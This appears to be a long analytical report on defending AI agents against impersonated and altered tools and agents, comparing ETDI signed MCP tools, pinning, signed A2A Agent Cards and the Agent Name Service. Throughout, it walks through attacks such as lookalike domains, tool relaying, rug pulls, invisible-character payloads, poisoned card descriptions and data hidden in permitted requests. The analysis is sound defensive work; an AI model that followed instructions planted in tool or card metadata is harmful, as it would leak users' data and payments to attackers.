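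Bhatt and colleagues also add a policy engine that checks the user, time, purpose and data involved before each call. It can limit which tools may call which others, and how often. Such a rule could stop a currency converter from triggering payments, but it wouldn't help a user who had approved the wrong invoice tool for making payments.

### Four invoice tools

The table shows what the basic version of ETDI does with four tools, assuming that the host has example.com's correct public key.

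| What the host receives | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of example.com's definition that claims to be from example.com, signed by someone without its key | The signature is invalid | The host rejects the tool |
| A lookalike from examp1e.com, signed with examp1e.com's own key | The signature is valid and the tool is new | The host asks the user to approve it |
| The genuine tool with a changed description, signed by example.com | The version or the fingerprint has changed | The host asks the user again |
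| The genuine tool with the same definition, but the server now copies every invoice to a third party | Everything matches | The host accepts the tool without asking |

The first result holds only if the imitator has to produce a new signature. But the imitator could copy example.com's signature along with the definition, and the signature would still be valid because the text is the same. Bhatt and colleagues don't include the server's address among the signed fields, so the host can't tell from the signature that the definition is coming from the wrong server. If the user had already approved the genuine tool, the host might not ask for approval at all.

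*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a competing proposal for signing MCP messages and tools, calls this tool relaying. Its solution is to include the tool author's web address in the signed text, so that the host can compare it with the server's address. Authors can leave the address out if they want other people to offer their tool, but then the host cannot make this comparison.

In the second case, examp1e.com doesn't need to forge anything. The user has just added what they believe is the invoicing company's server, so they expect an approval request. In the pseudocode, that request identifies the tool only by its ID. If the host also showed the verified provider, the user might notice the digit in examp1e.com.

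If the user has connected both servers and approved both tools, the model still has to choose between them. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) tested five models with one genuine tool and one from an attacker, varying the name, description and input schema of the attacker's tool in twelve combinations. The models failed most often when the attacker's tool had the same name as the genuine one, a description that suited the task and compatible inputs. In that case, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 often chose the attacker's tool, Claude Sonnet 5 more often asked the user which one they meant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did both.

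Asking the user is safer than guessing, but the user may know no more than the model. Anbiaee and colleagues conclude that hosts should tie each tool to a verified provider. If both tools had valid signatures, the host would still have to know which provider the user wants.

ETDI handles the third case well. An insider who edited the description of the company's sales-data tool without the private key would fail at the first step. If the insider had the key, the user would at least see a request to approve the new text.

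The fourth case is a rug pull that ETDI misses, although Bhatt and colleagues use a very similar one to explain why hosts need ETDI. In their example, a user approves version 1.0 of a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper. Weeks later, the provider changes the server code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads them. The tool is still labelled version 1.0. If its definition also stays the same, the signature remains valid and the fingerprint matches.

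The optional fingerprint of the web service's specification doesn't solve this. The specification lists the requests the service accepts and the answers it gives, and a server can secretly copy data without changing either. The provider also supplies the fingerprint, so a dishonest provider could keep the old one.

### The public key has to belong to the right company

ETDI's pseudocode receives the provider's public key as an input, so the host must find the right key before the check begins. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that keys could come with the host application, from a trusted registry, or through certificates like those websites use. They don't choose between these options or explain how to establish that a key belongs to example.com.

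If a host accepted the key that a server sent with its tools, the signature check would be worthless. An imitator could pass it by signing its own definition and sending the matching key.

A host could miss a change of provider. In the pseudocode, it stores the tool's ID, version, fingerprint and permissions, but not the provider's key. Suppose examp1e.com copies the genuine definition, including its ID, and signs it with its own key. If the host checks the signature with examp1e.com's key, the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the approved tool, so the host doesn't ask the user to approve it again. Storing the key with the approval would reveal the change, as would storing the old signature, which is optional in the design document.

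*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes ETDI as having a registry that holds the public keys and checks each signature against the developer's identity, but the ETDI design does not settle this. Such a registry would be a sensible way to build ETDI, and it could require the same proof of domain control as the official MCP Registry. A squatter who registered the lookalike domain examp1e.com would still pass the check, because the squatter's key would in fact belong to that domain.

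A company can avoid part of this problem by keeping its own list of trusted keys. *SPEC Tool Signing v1*, a specification for signed tools, distinguishes between an invalid signature and a valid signature from a key that is not on the list. The lookalike would fail because its key is not on the list, and the user would not have to decide anything. Somebody still has to get example.com's key from a reliable source and add it to the list, much as an administrator has to approve the right address.

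### Pinning without a signature

Pinning detects changed definitions by comparing fingerprints, so it needs no signatures. Software developers already do something similar with lockfiles, which record the exact package versions a project uses. The database company DataStax applies pinning to MCP in *mcp trust*. A program called toolprint, which never runs the tools, requests the tool lists from the servers and stores a fingerprint of each definition in a file. If a definition later changes, an automated check fails and the developers can compare the old and new text.

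Another program, mcpseal, sits between the host and its servers. According to its PyPI page, it checks every definition on the way to the host and blocks any that no longer match the pinned version. Neither program needs the provider's help, so users can pin definitions from servers that don't support ETDI.

Pinning doesn't help a user who started with examp1e.com. Signatures could help, but only if the host already had example.com's public key and information showing that the user wanted example.com.

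The two invoice tools also have identical definitions, and therefore identical fingerprints. If someone changed the address in the settings from example.com to examp1e.com, a program that compared only definitions would not detect the change. Sharif avoids this by storing each fingerprint under the server's address and the tool's name, so the same tool at a new address counts as new.

The software project Assay already had pinning when its developers decided to add signatures. Assay's *ADR 011 Tool Signing* explains that they also wanted to know who had published a tool and to be able to prove it later. Signatures also help with updates. When a fingerprint changes, pinning cannot distinguish between a new release from example.com and an intruder's edit, but a valid signature shows that whoever changed the text had example.com's key.

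Fingerprints and signatures protect only the fields they include. The mcpseal page lists the name, description and input schema as the fields it fingerprints, and Sharif's signed text adds only the author's address. A server could therefore change a tool's title, its icon or its declaration that it is read-only without failing either check. A read-only declaration made a large difference in one of the WebMCP experiments.

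The July version of the protocol has made pinning a little easier because a server's tool list no longer varies between connections, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A company can therefore request the list over two connections and treat any difference as suspicious. A malicious server can ignore the rule, but it then risks being detected.

### Asking the user again

ETDI and some forms of pinning depend on how the user responds when the host asks for a new approval. Honest providers also correct spelling mistakes and add inputs, and each change triggers a new request. A user who has approved ten harmless updates may not read the eleventh. Bhatt and colleagues recognise that the requests need careful design, but they did not test any with users.

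The host may also not show everything the model reads. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) deals with text made of special characters that are invisible on the approval screen but remain in the definition sent to the model. If a server added such characters, the fingerprint would change, but the user might then compare two descriptions that look the same and approve the new one. A host could refuse definitions that contain invisible characters, or make those characters visible.

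A user who reviews only `send_invoice` can also miss tool shadowing, because the instruction is in another tool's description. Approval requests are more useful if the host marks exactly what changed and where. DataStax leaves this review to its developers, who are probably more likely than a user in the middle of sending an invoice to read a changed line.

### The comparison with early HTTPS

Nik Kale, an engineer who works on AI platforms and security, warns in a guest post for VentureBeat that signed tools could repeat a mistake from the early 2000s, when many people took HTTPS as a sign that a website was safe. HTTPS encrypts the connection, and the site's certificate shows which domain the user has reached, but a criminal can get a valid certificate for a fraudulent site. Kale argues that signed tools would likewise give users strong assurances about identity without showing whether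 the tool deserves their trust.

The comparison is fair, but in one respect it makes ETDI look more complete than it is. Browsers came with a list of authorities that could confirm which key belonged to which domain, while ETDI doesn't settle who would do this for tools. Sharif notes a similar limit in his own proposal, where a malicious operator can put a valid signature on a poisoned tool definition. The signature still has some value, because other users can block the key once somebody discovers the fraud. But if new keys are free and nobody checks who holds them, the attacker can return with a new key the same day.

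Kale proposes a program between the host and the server that makes three checks each time the agent calls a tool:

| Check | What the program does | What the fake invoice tool could do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery binding | Confirms that this is the tool the agent accepted earlier | Get the agent to accept it from the start |
| Allowed addresses | Stops the tool if it connects to an address it has not declared | Declare examp1e.com as its normal address |
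| Output schema | Flags answers that don't have the declared form | Return a confirmation in the correct form |

These checks would catch a currency converter that started sending data to an undeclared address, which neither a signature nor pinning would reveal. They are much weaker against a tool that was fake from the start, because its provider writes the declarations. Kale rates the remaining risk of impersonation as high if nothing protects the agent's original choice of tool.

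The second check also requires the program to see the server's own connections. A company can arrange this for servers on its own machines. But if the server runs at examp1e.com, the company sees the invoice arrive there but not where it goes next. Kale estimates that simple checks add less than 10 milliseconds to each call, though he doesn't describe a test.

In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested tools that had valid signatures and did their advertised jobs, but also hid confidential data in requests to a permitted address. A guard from Meta that restricts where tools can send data blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address, but missed the hidden data in every trial. Aun and colleagues don't call this a fault in the guard, since it is meant to control only the destination of each request, not its content.

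One proposed defence limits the data a tool can see. For each call, the system starts fresh copies of the tool, and each copy receives only the data that its destination may see. The researchers detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, whereas they detected it in 5.9 to 74.5 percent of runs under the other defences they tested. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

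The prototype runs on the user's side with servers written in Python, so it cannot control a remote server. Someone also has to decide which data each destination may receive. If the company has allowed the imitator's domain, examp1e.com, to receive invoices, the imitator will still get them.

Chen and colleagues' method, which compares a tool's answers with recorded ones, can also choose between tools. In a test with eight imitators that had copied the genuine tool's description, it picked the genuine tool in 95.6 percent of cases, while methods that relied on descriptions did about as well as chance. The test included only cases in which at least one imitator answered differently from the genuine tool. A stricter setting made no mistakes but reached a decision in only 15.3 percent of cases. Unlike ETDI, this method could detect changed behaviour behind an unchanged definition. It could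 not detect an imitator that gets its answers from the real example.com and keeps a copy of the data.

### Code, drafts and open proposals

Bhatt and colleagues have published code for ETDI as a modified version of the Python development kit for MCP. PyPI's *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security* lists a single release, 1.0.1. The security features are optional, so existing servers and hosts continue to work. The strictest of three security levels blocks all unverified tools, while the basic level, intended for development and testing, does not use OAuth.

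The sample program on the page approves every verified tool without asking the user. A real host could ask for approval, but a developer who copied the sample would leave out the step that is supposed to protect the user from a correctly signed lookalike tool.

The package is called `mcp-etdi`, but the page's installation command specifies `mcp[etdi]`, which means the package `mcp` with an option called `etdi`. The name `mcp` belongs to the official development kit. If that kit has no such option, a user who follows the instructions will normally get the kit without ETDI, with only a warning that something is missing. PyPI also has no signed record of where the ETDI files came from, although it supports such records.

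The Model Context Protocol has not adopted signed tool definitions. In late November 2026, its index of accepted and final proposals contained none on signing or pinning them. A more modest proposal, SEP-1766, would require servers to publish a fingerprint of every tool. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), the proposal was still open on 1 May, but Hangar's developers had decided to support it in advance. Published fingerprints would make versions easier to compare, but a server that changes a tool can publish a new fingerprint at the same time.

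Sharif has submitted his proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months and is not a standard. The March 2026 version relies on MCP's opening handshake, which the July version of the protocol removed. Sharif published a revision in August that expires in February 2027.

A related design is already in use, according to its developer. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a signed statement that identifies a server and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. The statement can also specify the addresses where it is valid. The host checks it against a fixed list of trusted keys. The statement does not contain the tool definitions, so changing a tool's description would not invalidate it.

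Metere combines this with a list of permitted tools for each server. If the currency converter later added `send_invoice`, the host would refuse to call it because it was not on the list. To support Google's Gmail server, for which Google publishes no such statement, the developers registered the server's address and permitted tools themselves. Metere reports that the system blocked every attack in his own tests, but says it doesn't stop an approved server from misusing its permitted tools.

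There appears to be no independent test of ETDI from 2025 or 2026, and Bhatt and colleagues report no experiments. *Systematization of Knowledge* recommends checking signatures both when a host loads a tool and when it calls one, but describes ETDI without measuring how well it works. Researchers could start by giving people two correctly signed invoice tools, one of them from the lookalike domain examp1e.com, and counting how many people approve that one.

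## Agent Name Service and signed Agent Cards

An agent can pass work to another agent instead of calling a tool. A furniture maker's accounting agent, for example, might ask the invoicing company's agent to bill a customer, chase the payment and report back. An imitator's agent that gets this job can learn more than a fake `send_invoice` tool would, because the accounting agent describes the task in ordinary text, attaches files and answers its questions.

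The main open standard for such delegation is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and later contributed to the Linux Foundation. Under A2A, an agent publishes a file called an Agent Card at a fixed place on its domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json` (Lane, 2026, *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*). The card lists the agent's web address, the login methods it accepts and its skills, each with a name, a description and examples (A2A Project, *Agent Discovery*). Other agents read the card to decide whether to give this agent a task.

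### How a false card attracts work

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reports two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks described. In the first, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the web address. In the second, the attacker hides instructions to the model in a card's descriptions or examples, which is tool poisoning through a card instead of a tool definition.

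In the invoice case, the first attack could work like this:

1. The imitator copies example.com's card, replaces the address with one at examp1e.com and submits the card to a public catalogue.
2. The accounting agent searches the catalogue for an invoicing agent and reads the card.
3. Its model finds that the skills fit the task and chooses this agent.
4. The accounting agent's software takes the first address in the card that it can use, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, and sends the task there.

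A2A also lets an agent pause a task to ask for a credential or a person's approval, so the fake agent could ask for the key to the real invoicing service. Ghumare advises sending credentials over a separate channel that the requesting agent controls, so that other agents in the chain cannot read them. This would not protect the key here, because the fake agent is the one requesting it and would control the channel.

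An imitator can attract tasks without copying another agent's card. A2A has no standard registry and no fixed vocabulary for skills, so unless a developer has written routing rules, a model chooses an agent by comparing the task with whatever is written on the cards. A well-worded card probably has an advantage similar to the one found in the experiments on tool descriptions, though those experiments did not test agents.

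### What a signature on a card covers

A2A has allowed signatures on Agent Cards since version 0.3, and version 1.0, from 2026, specifies how to make and check them. The publisher converts the card to a standard form, so that differences in spacing or order don't matter, then signs it and adds the signature to the card. The signature includes the key's identifier and can include a web address for downloading the key. The client converts the received card to the same form and checks the signature with that key.

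An Agent Card's signature covers the agent's address as well as its skills. If an imitator copies example.com's signed card unchanged, tasks still go to example.com, and if the imitator changes the address, the signature no longer matches. ETDI's signed tool definitions leave out the server's address, so an imitator can reuse them.

However, many clients may never check signatures. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* reports that the specification makes signatures optional, and recommends that clients verify any signature present. In the agent-building framework AG2, developers have to switch on signing and checking separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, documentation for a tool that audits websites, calls unsigned cards "fine".

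A client that checks signatures only on signed cards would accept the altered card if the imitator deleted its signature. The signature check in A2A's Python development kit reports an error for an unsigned card, so a client that runs it on every card would reject this one.

As with signed tools, the imitator can sign the altered card with its own key, so the client needs a list of acceptable keys or publishers. A2A leaves that list to whoever runs the client. Lumar's tool also looks for cards that use test keys from published internet standards, which anyone can sign with because their private halves are public.

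*Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft for another card format, lists weak identity checks among A2A's faults and proposes showing each reader only part of a card. An imitator would then have less to copy, but a company that wants work from strangers still has to show them its skills.

Even a genuine card may not describe the program that is running. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) points out that nothing in a card inherently connects the two. Red Hat's answer is Rossoctl, which manages agents on a company's servers. According to Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026), Rossoctl gives each running agent a cryptographic identity and verifies that identity before trusting the card. This approach suits a company's own agents better than a stranger's agent at examp1e.com.

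### A directory with the skill in the name

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a proposed directory where agents can look up other agents and check their certificates. Huang, Narajala and colleagues presented the first design in *Agent Name Service (ANS)* in May 2025. Three of the paper's four authors had written the April paper on tool squatting.

A name in this design has six parts:

| Part | Example for the invoicing agent |
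|---|---|
| Protocol | `a2a` |
| Agent ID | `invoiceSender` |
| Capability | `invoicing` |
| Provider | `Example` |
| Version | `1.0.0` |
| Extension, for details such as a region | `eu` |

The full name would be `a2a://invoiceSender.invoicing.Example.v1.0.0.eu`.

To register an agent, a company sends the agent's details to a registration authority and requests a certificate, a signed file that ties a name to a public key. The registration authority checks the company's identity, automatically or by hand, and has a certificate authority issue the certificate. It then stores the certificate and the agent's details in the registry. The company has to renew both before they expire.

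Another agent finds the invoicing agent in four steps:

1. It sends the name to ANS, with the range of versions it can use.
2. ANS looks for agents with the same protocol, ID, capability and provider, and picks the newest suitable version.
3. ANS fetches that agent's record and checks the signature and the certificate, including whether anyone has revoked the certificate.
4. ANS returns the address in a signed answer. The client checks this signature and, by default, can reuse the answer for five minutes.

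The third step of the pseudocode fetches the record by agent ID alone. Two providers therefore cannot both have an agent called `invoiceSender`, and an imitator who registers that ID first would keep the real company from using it.

### Names based on domains

Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, reduced the name to a version and a domain, such as `ans://v1.0.0.invoices.example.com`. Courtney works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names. Registration in this version takes five steps:

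1. The company submits its domain, the version, at least one address for the agent and a certificate request.
2. The registration authority checks that the company controls the domain, through a DNS record or a file on the website.
3. The company receives two certificates. A public certificate authority issues an ordinary website certificate for the domain, unless the company already has one. A private certificate authority issues another for the full ANS name, including the version.
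4. The registration authority enters the registration in a public log, whose design makes any later change or deletion detectable.
5. The company publishes DNS records that point to the agent's card and its log entry.

A client that knows the domain looks up these records, picks the newest version that uses A2A and downloads the card. It can then check the agent at three levels:

| Level | What the client checks |
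|---|---|
| Bronze | The website certificate is valid |
| Silver | The certificate also matches a fingerprint in the domain's DNS records |
| Gold | The log also contains the registration |

Every browser already makes the Bronze check, so a client that stops there gains nothing from ANS. Silver works only if the domain signs its DNS records, which many domains don't do. If the client can't reach the log, it falls back from Gold to Silver and records the downgrade, though for a large payment it would be safer to wait until the log is reachable.

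Monitoring programs compare the live DNS records and cards with the log. Courtney and colleagues give a sample report in which a DNS record points to a malicious card. The monitors should notice such a change within 24 hours, but the registration authority may not act on a single monitor's report, so the attack could last a day or more.

### A lookalike and an agent that overstates its skills

Suppose examp1e.com publishes its own card and registers its agent correctly. Suppose also that an unrelated company at example.net offers a genuine invoicing agent but claims on its card that the agent can apply every EU country's tax rules, when it handles only Germany's. The table shows how the systems treat these two agents.

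| System | Lookalike at examp1e.com | Overstated skills at example.net |
|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | Passes, unless the client accepts only publishers it knows | Passes |
| ANS, 2025 design | Passes, unless the registration authority recognises the imitation | A test may expose it |
| ANS v2 | Passes at all three levels | Passes at all three levels |

Courtney and colleagues begin their draft with an example in which a company's agent has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, and an attacker has set up a lookalike domain with a valid website certificate. They object that the certificate proves only control of the domain. But ANS v2 requires the same proof, so an attacker who controls a lookalike domain such as examp1e.com can get both certificates and an entry in the log.

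Companies can add stronger evidence, such as a Legal Entity Identifier (an international code for registered organisations) or a website certificate whose issuer has also checked the organisation. Both are optional but raise an agent's score in a separate rating service called a Trust Index. An imitator can omit them and still pass with any client that doesn't require them.

The log may be more useful against lookalikes. A client could see that examp1e.com was registered only last week, and the real company could watch for new names similar to its own.

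The log also records when a domain changes hands. If example.com expires and a stranger buys it, the registration authority must revoke the old registration once it notices, a rule the MCP Registry lacks. But the stranger can then register a new version, and a rating service that scores by domain might credit the stranger with the previous owner's good record.

Only the 2025 design includes a test for overstated skills. The registry or another agent gives the agent being tested a task with a known answer, such as classifying a text's sentiment, and compares the result with that agent's claimed accuracy. An agent that answers wrongly can face more tests or lose its registration. A few sample invoices for French customers might expose example.net's agent, if the testers knew the French rules and the agent did not recognise the test.

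Huang and colleagues would also use zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. For example, an agent could prove that it has access to a tax database, but that proof would not show that it applies the rules correctly.

ANS v2 drops these tests. Its log can store a fingerprint of the skills that example.net declared, which proves that the company made the claim and when. Audits, transaction records and customer disputes are supposed to show whether the claim is true, although disputes arise only after somebody has received a wrong invoice. The Trust Index combines all three into a score.

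The second example in Courtney and colleagues' draft is a rug pull, in which a company passes an audit and then quietly replaces the model behind its agent. The draft requires a new version number for every change, but, as with ETDI, a company that keeps the old number still passes. The draft leaves to future work the problem of proving which program is actually running.

### Sixty-five cards and one large registry

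Few organisations publish Agent Cards, and most of the cards have errors. Lane's site API Evangelist searched the hosts in its catalogue of 22,341 entries and found cards from 65 organisations (*The A2A Standard*, 2026). Software that follows the specification could read only ten of them. Some listed skills in the wrong format, and others were not at the standard address. The count would miss agents that companies use only internally. The specification's GitHub repository had 25,221 stars, so interest in A2A is much greater than its public use.

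GoDaddy runs a working version of ANS, which it opened to developers in November 2025. According to GoDaddy's *Register a new agent with the ANS*, the service covers domains bought from GoDaddy and other sellers. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* lets people search for registered agents, each of which has two certificates and a log entry.

Registered agents receive an "ANS-verified" badge, according to TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?*. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting company systems, has added GoDaddy's service to its platform. According to MuleSoft's *Register Agents with GoDaddy ANS*, the platform uses proof of domain ownership to show whether an agent is "trusted and verified". Domain ownership supports calling an agent verified, but it doesn't show that the agent can be trusted.

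ANS is not an internet standard. Huang and colleagues submitted the first design to the Internet Engineering Task Force in May 2025, and that draft expired in November. Courtney and colleagues replaced it with ANS v2, which they submitted as individuals. Their April 2026 version was due to expire on 15 October.

Neither group reports how often its system stops an impostor. Huang and colleagues list impersonation as a threat and certificates as the remedy, but leave evaluating a prototype to future work. Courtney and colleagues set targets for speed and availability, such as activating a registration in a median of under two minutes, but none for protection against lookalikes.

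### One operator or several registries

The same company may run both the registration authority and the log. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who took over that company's systems could forge entries with no independent check on them. An attacker could add an agent for invoices.example.com that the domain's owner never registered. Clients must also trust the private certificate authority that issues ANS certificates, and the registration authority's operator may run that too.

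Their main remedy is to publish the log's fingerprint regularly on a public ledger that the operator doesn't control. This would expose any change to old entries. It would not stop someone from adding a forged entry, but the real company could find the forgery by checking the log.

They also propose letting an agent register with one organisation and use a log run by another. The protocol allows this, but they list a network of interoperable registration authorities as future work.

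Several other systems compete with ANS. *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)* (Nemethi, 2026) puts an agent's address and protocol in a DNS record and has the agent prove that it holds a particular key. *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* (specification.website) describes a file in which a domain lists all its agents and MCP servers. *Agent Name System (ANS)* (Song and Yuan, 2026) uses the same abbreviation for a different system, whose names begin with `agent://`. If a company registered in one system and a client searched another, the client might find only an imitator.

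Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* suggests that the systems can work together, with one locating an agent, another describing it and a third establishing trust. Courtney and colleagues similarly argue that a client can use DNS-AID, a rival system, to find where to connect and ANS to determine whether to trust the agent, and that a domain can publish records for both. A client would still need a rule for agents that appear in only one system.

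### Who may own "invoicing"

Each 2025 name includes a capability, such as `invoicing`, so someone has to decide who may use it and what an agent must do to qualify. Several providers can use the same capability because each name also includes a provider. But the provider is a plain word, such as `Example`, and nothing in the name connects it to example.com. Huang and colleagues recognise the danger of squatting and suggest that an organisation similar to ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, might have to manage capabilities and provider names.

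GoDaddy first kept the capability in the name and added a domain at the end, as in `mcp://sentimentAnalyzer.textAnalysis.AcmeCorp.v1.0.example.com`, the sample name in its *Building trust at internet scale*. The company has since adopted the shorter v2 format described in its *ANS Developer Documentation*.

Because ANS names don't include capabilities, nobody has to allocate the word `invoicing`, but companies can still compete for such words in domain names and display names. The owner of invoices.com could register `ans://v1.0.0.invoices.com` and benefit from the generic word without offering a better service. An agent also has a display name of up to 64 characters, separate from its ANS name. Courtney and colleagues don't require display names to be unique, so the agent at examp1e.com could call itself "Example Invoices".

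Courtney and colleagues leave the rules for allocating names and settling disputes to a future paper, as Huang and colleagues did a year earlier. For now, an accounting agent that searches for "invoicing" depends on the search service's ranking. Courtney and colleagues expect several such services to compete, each with its own index.
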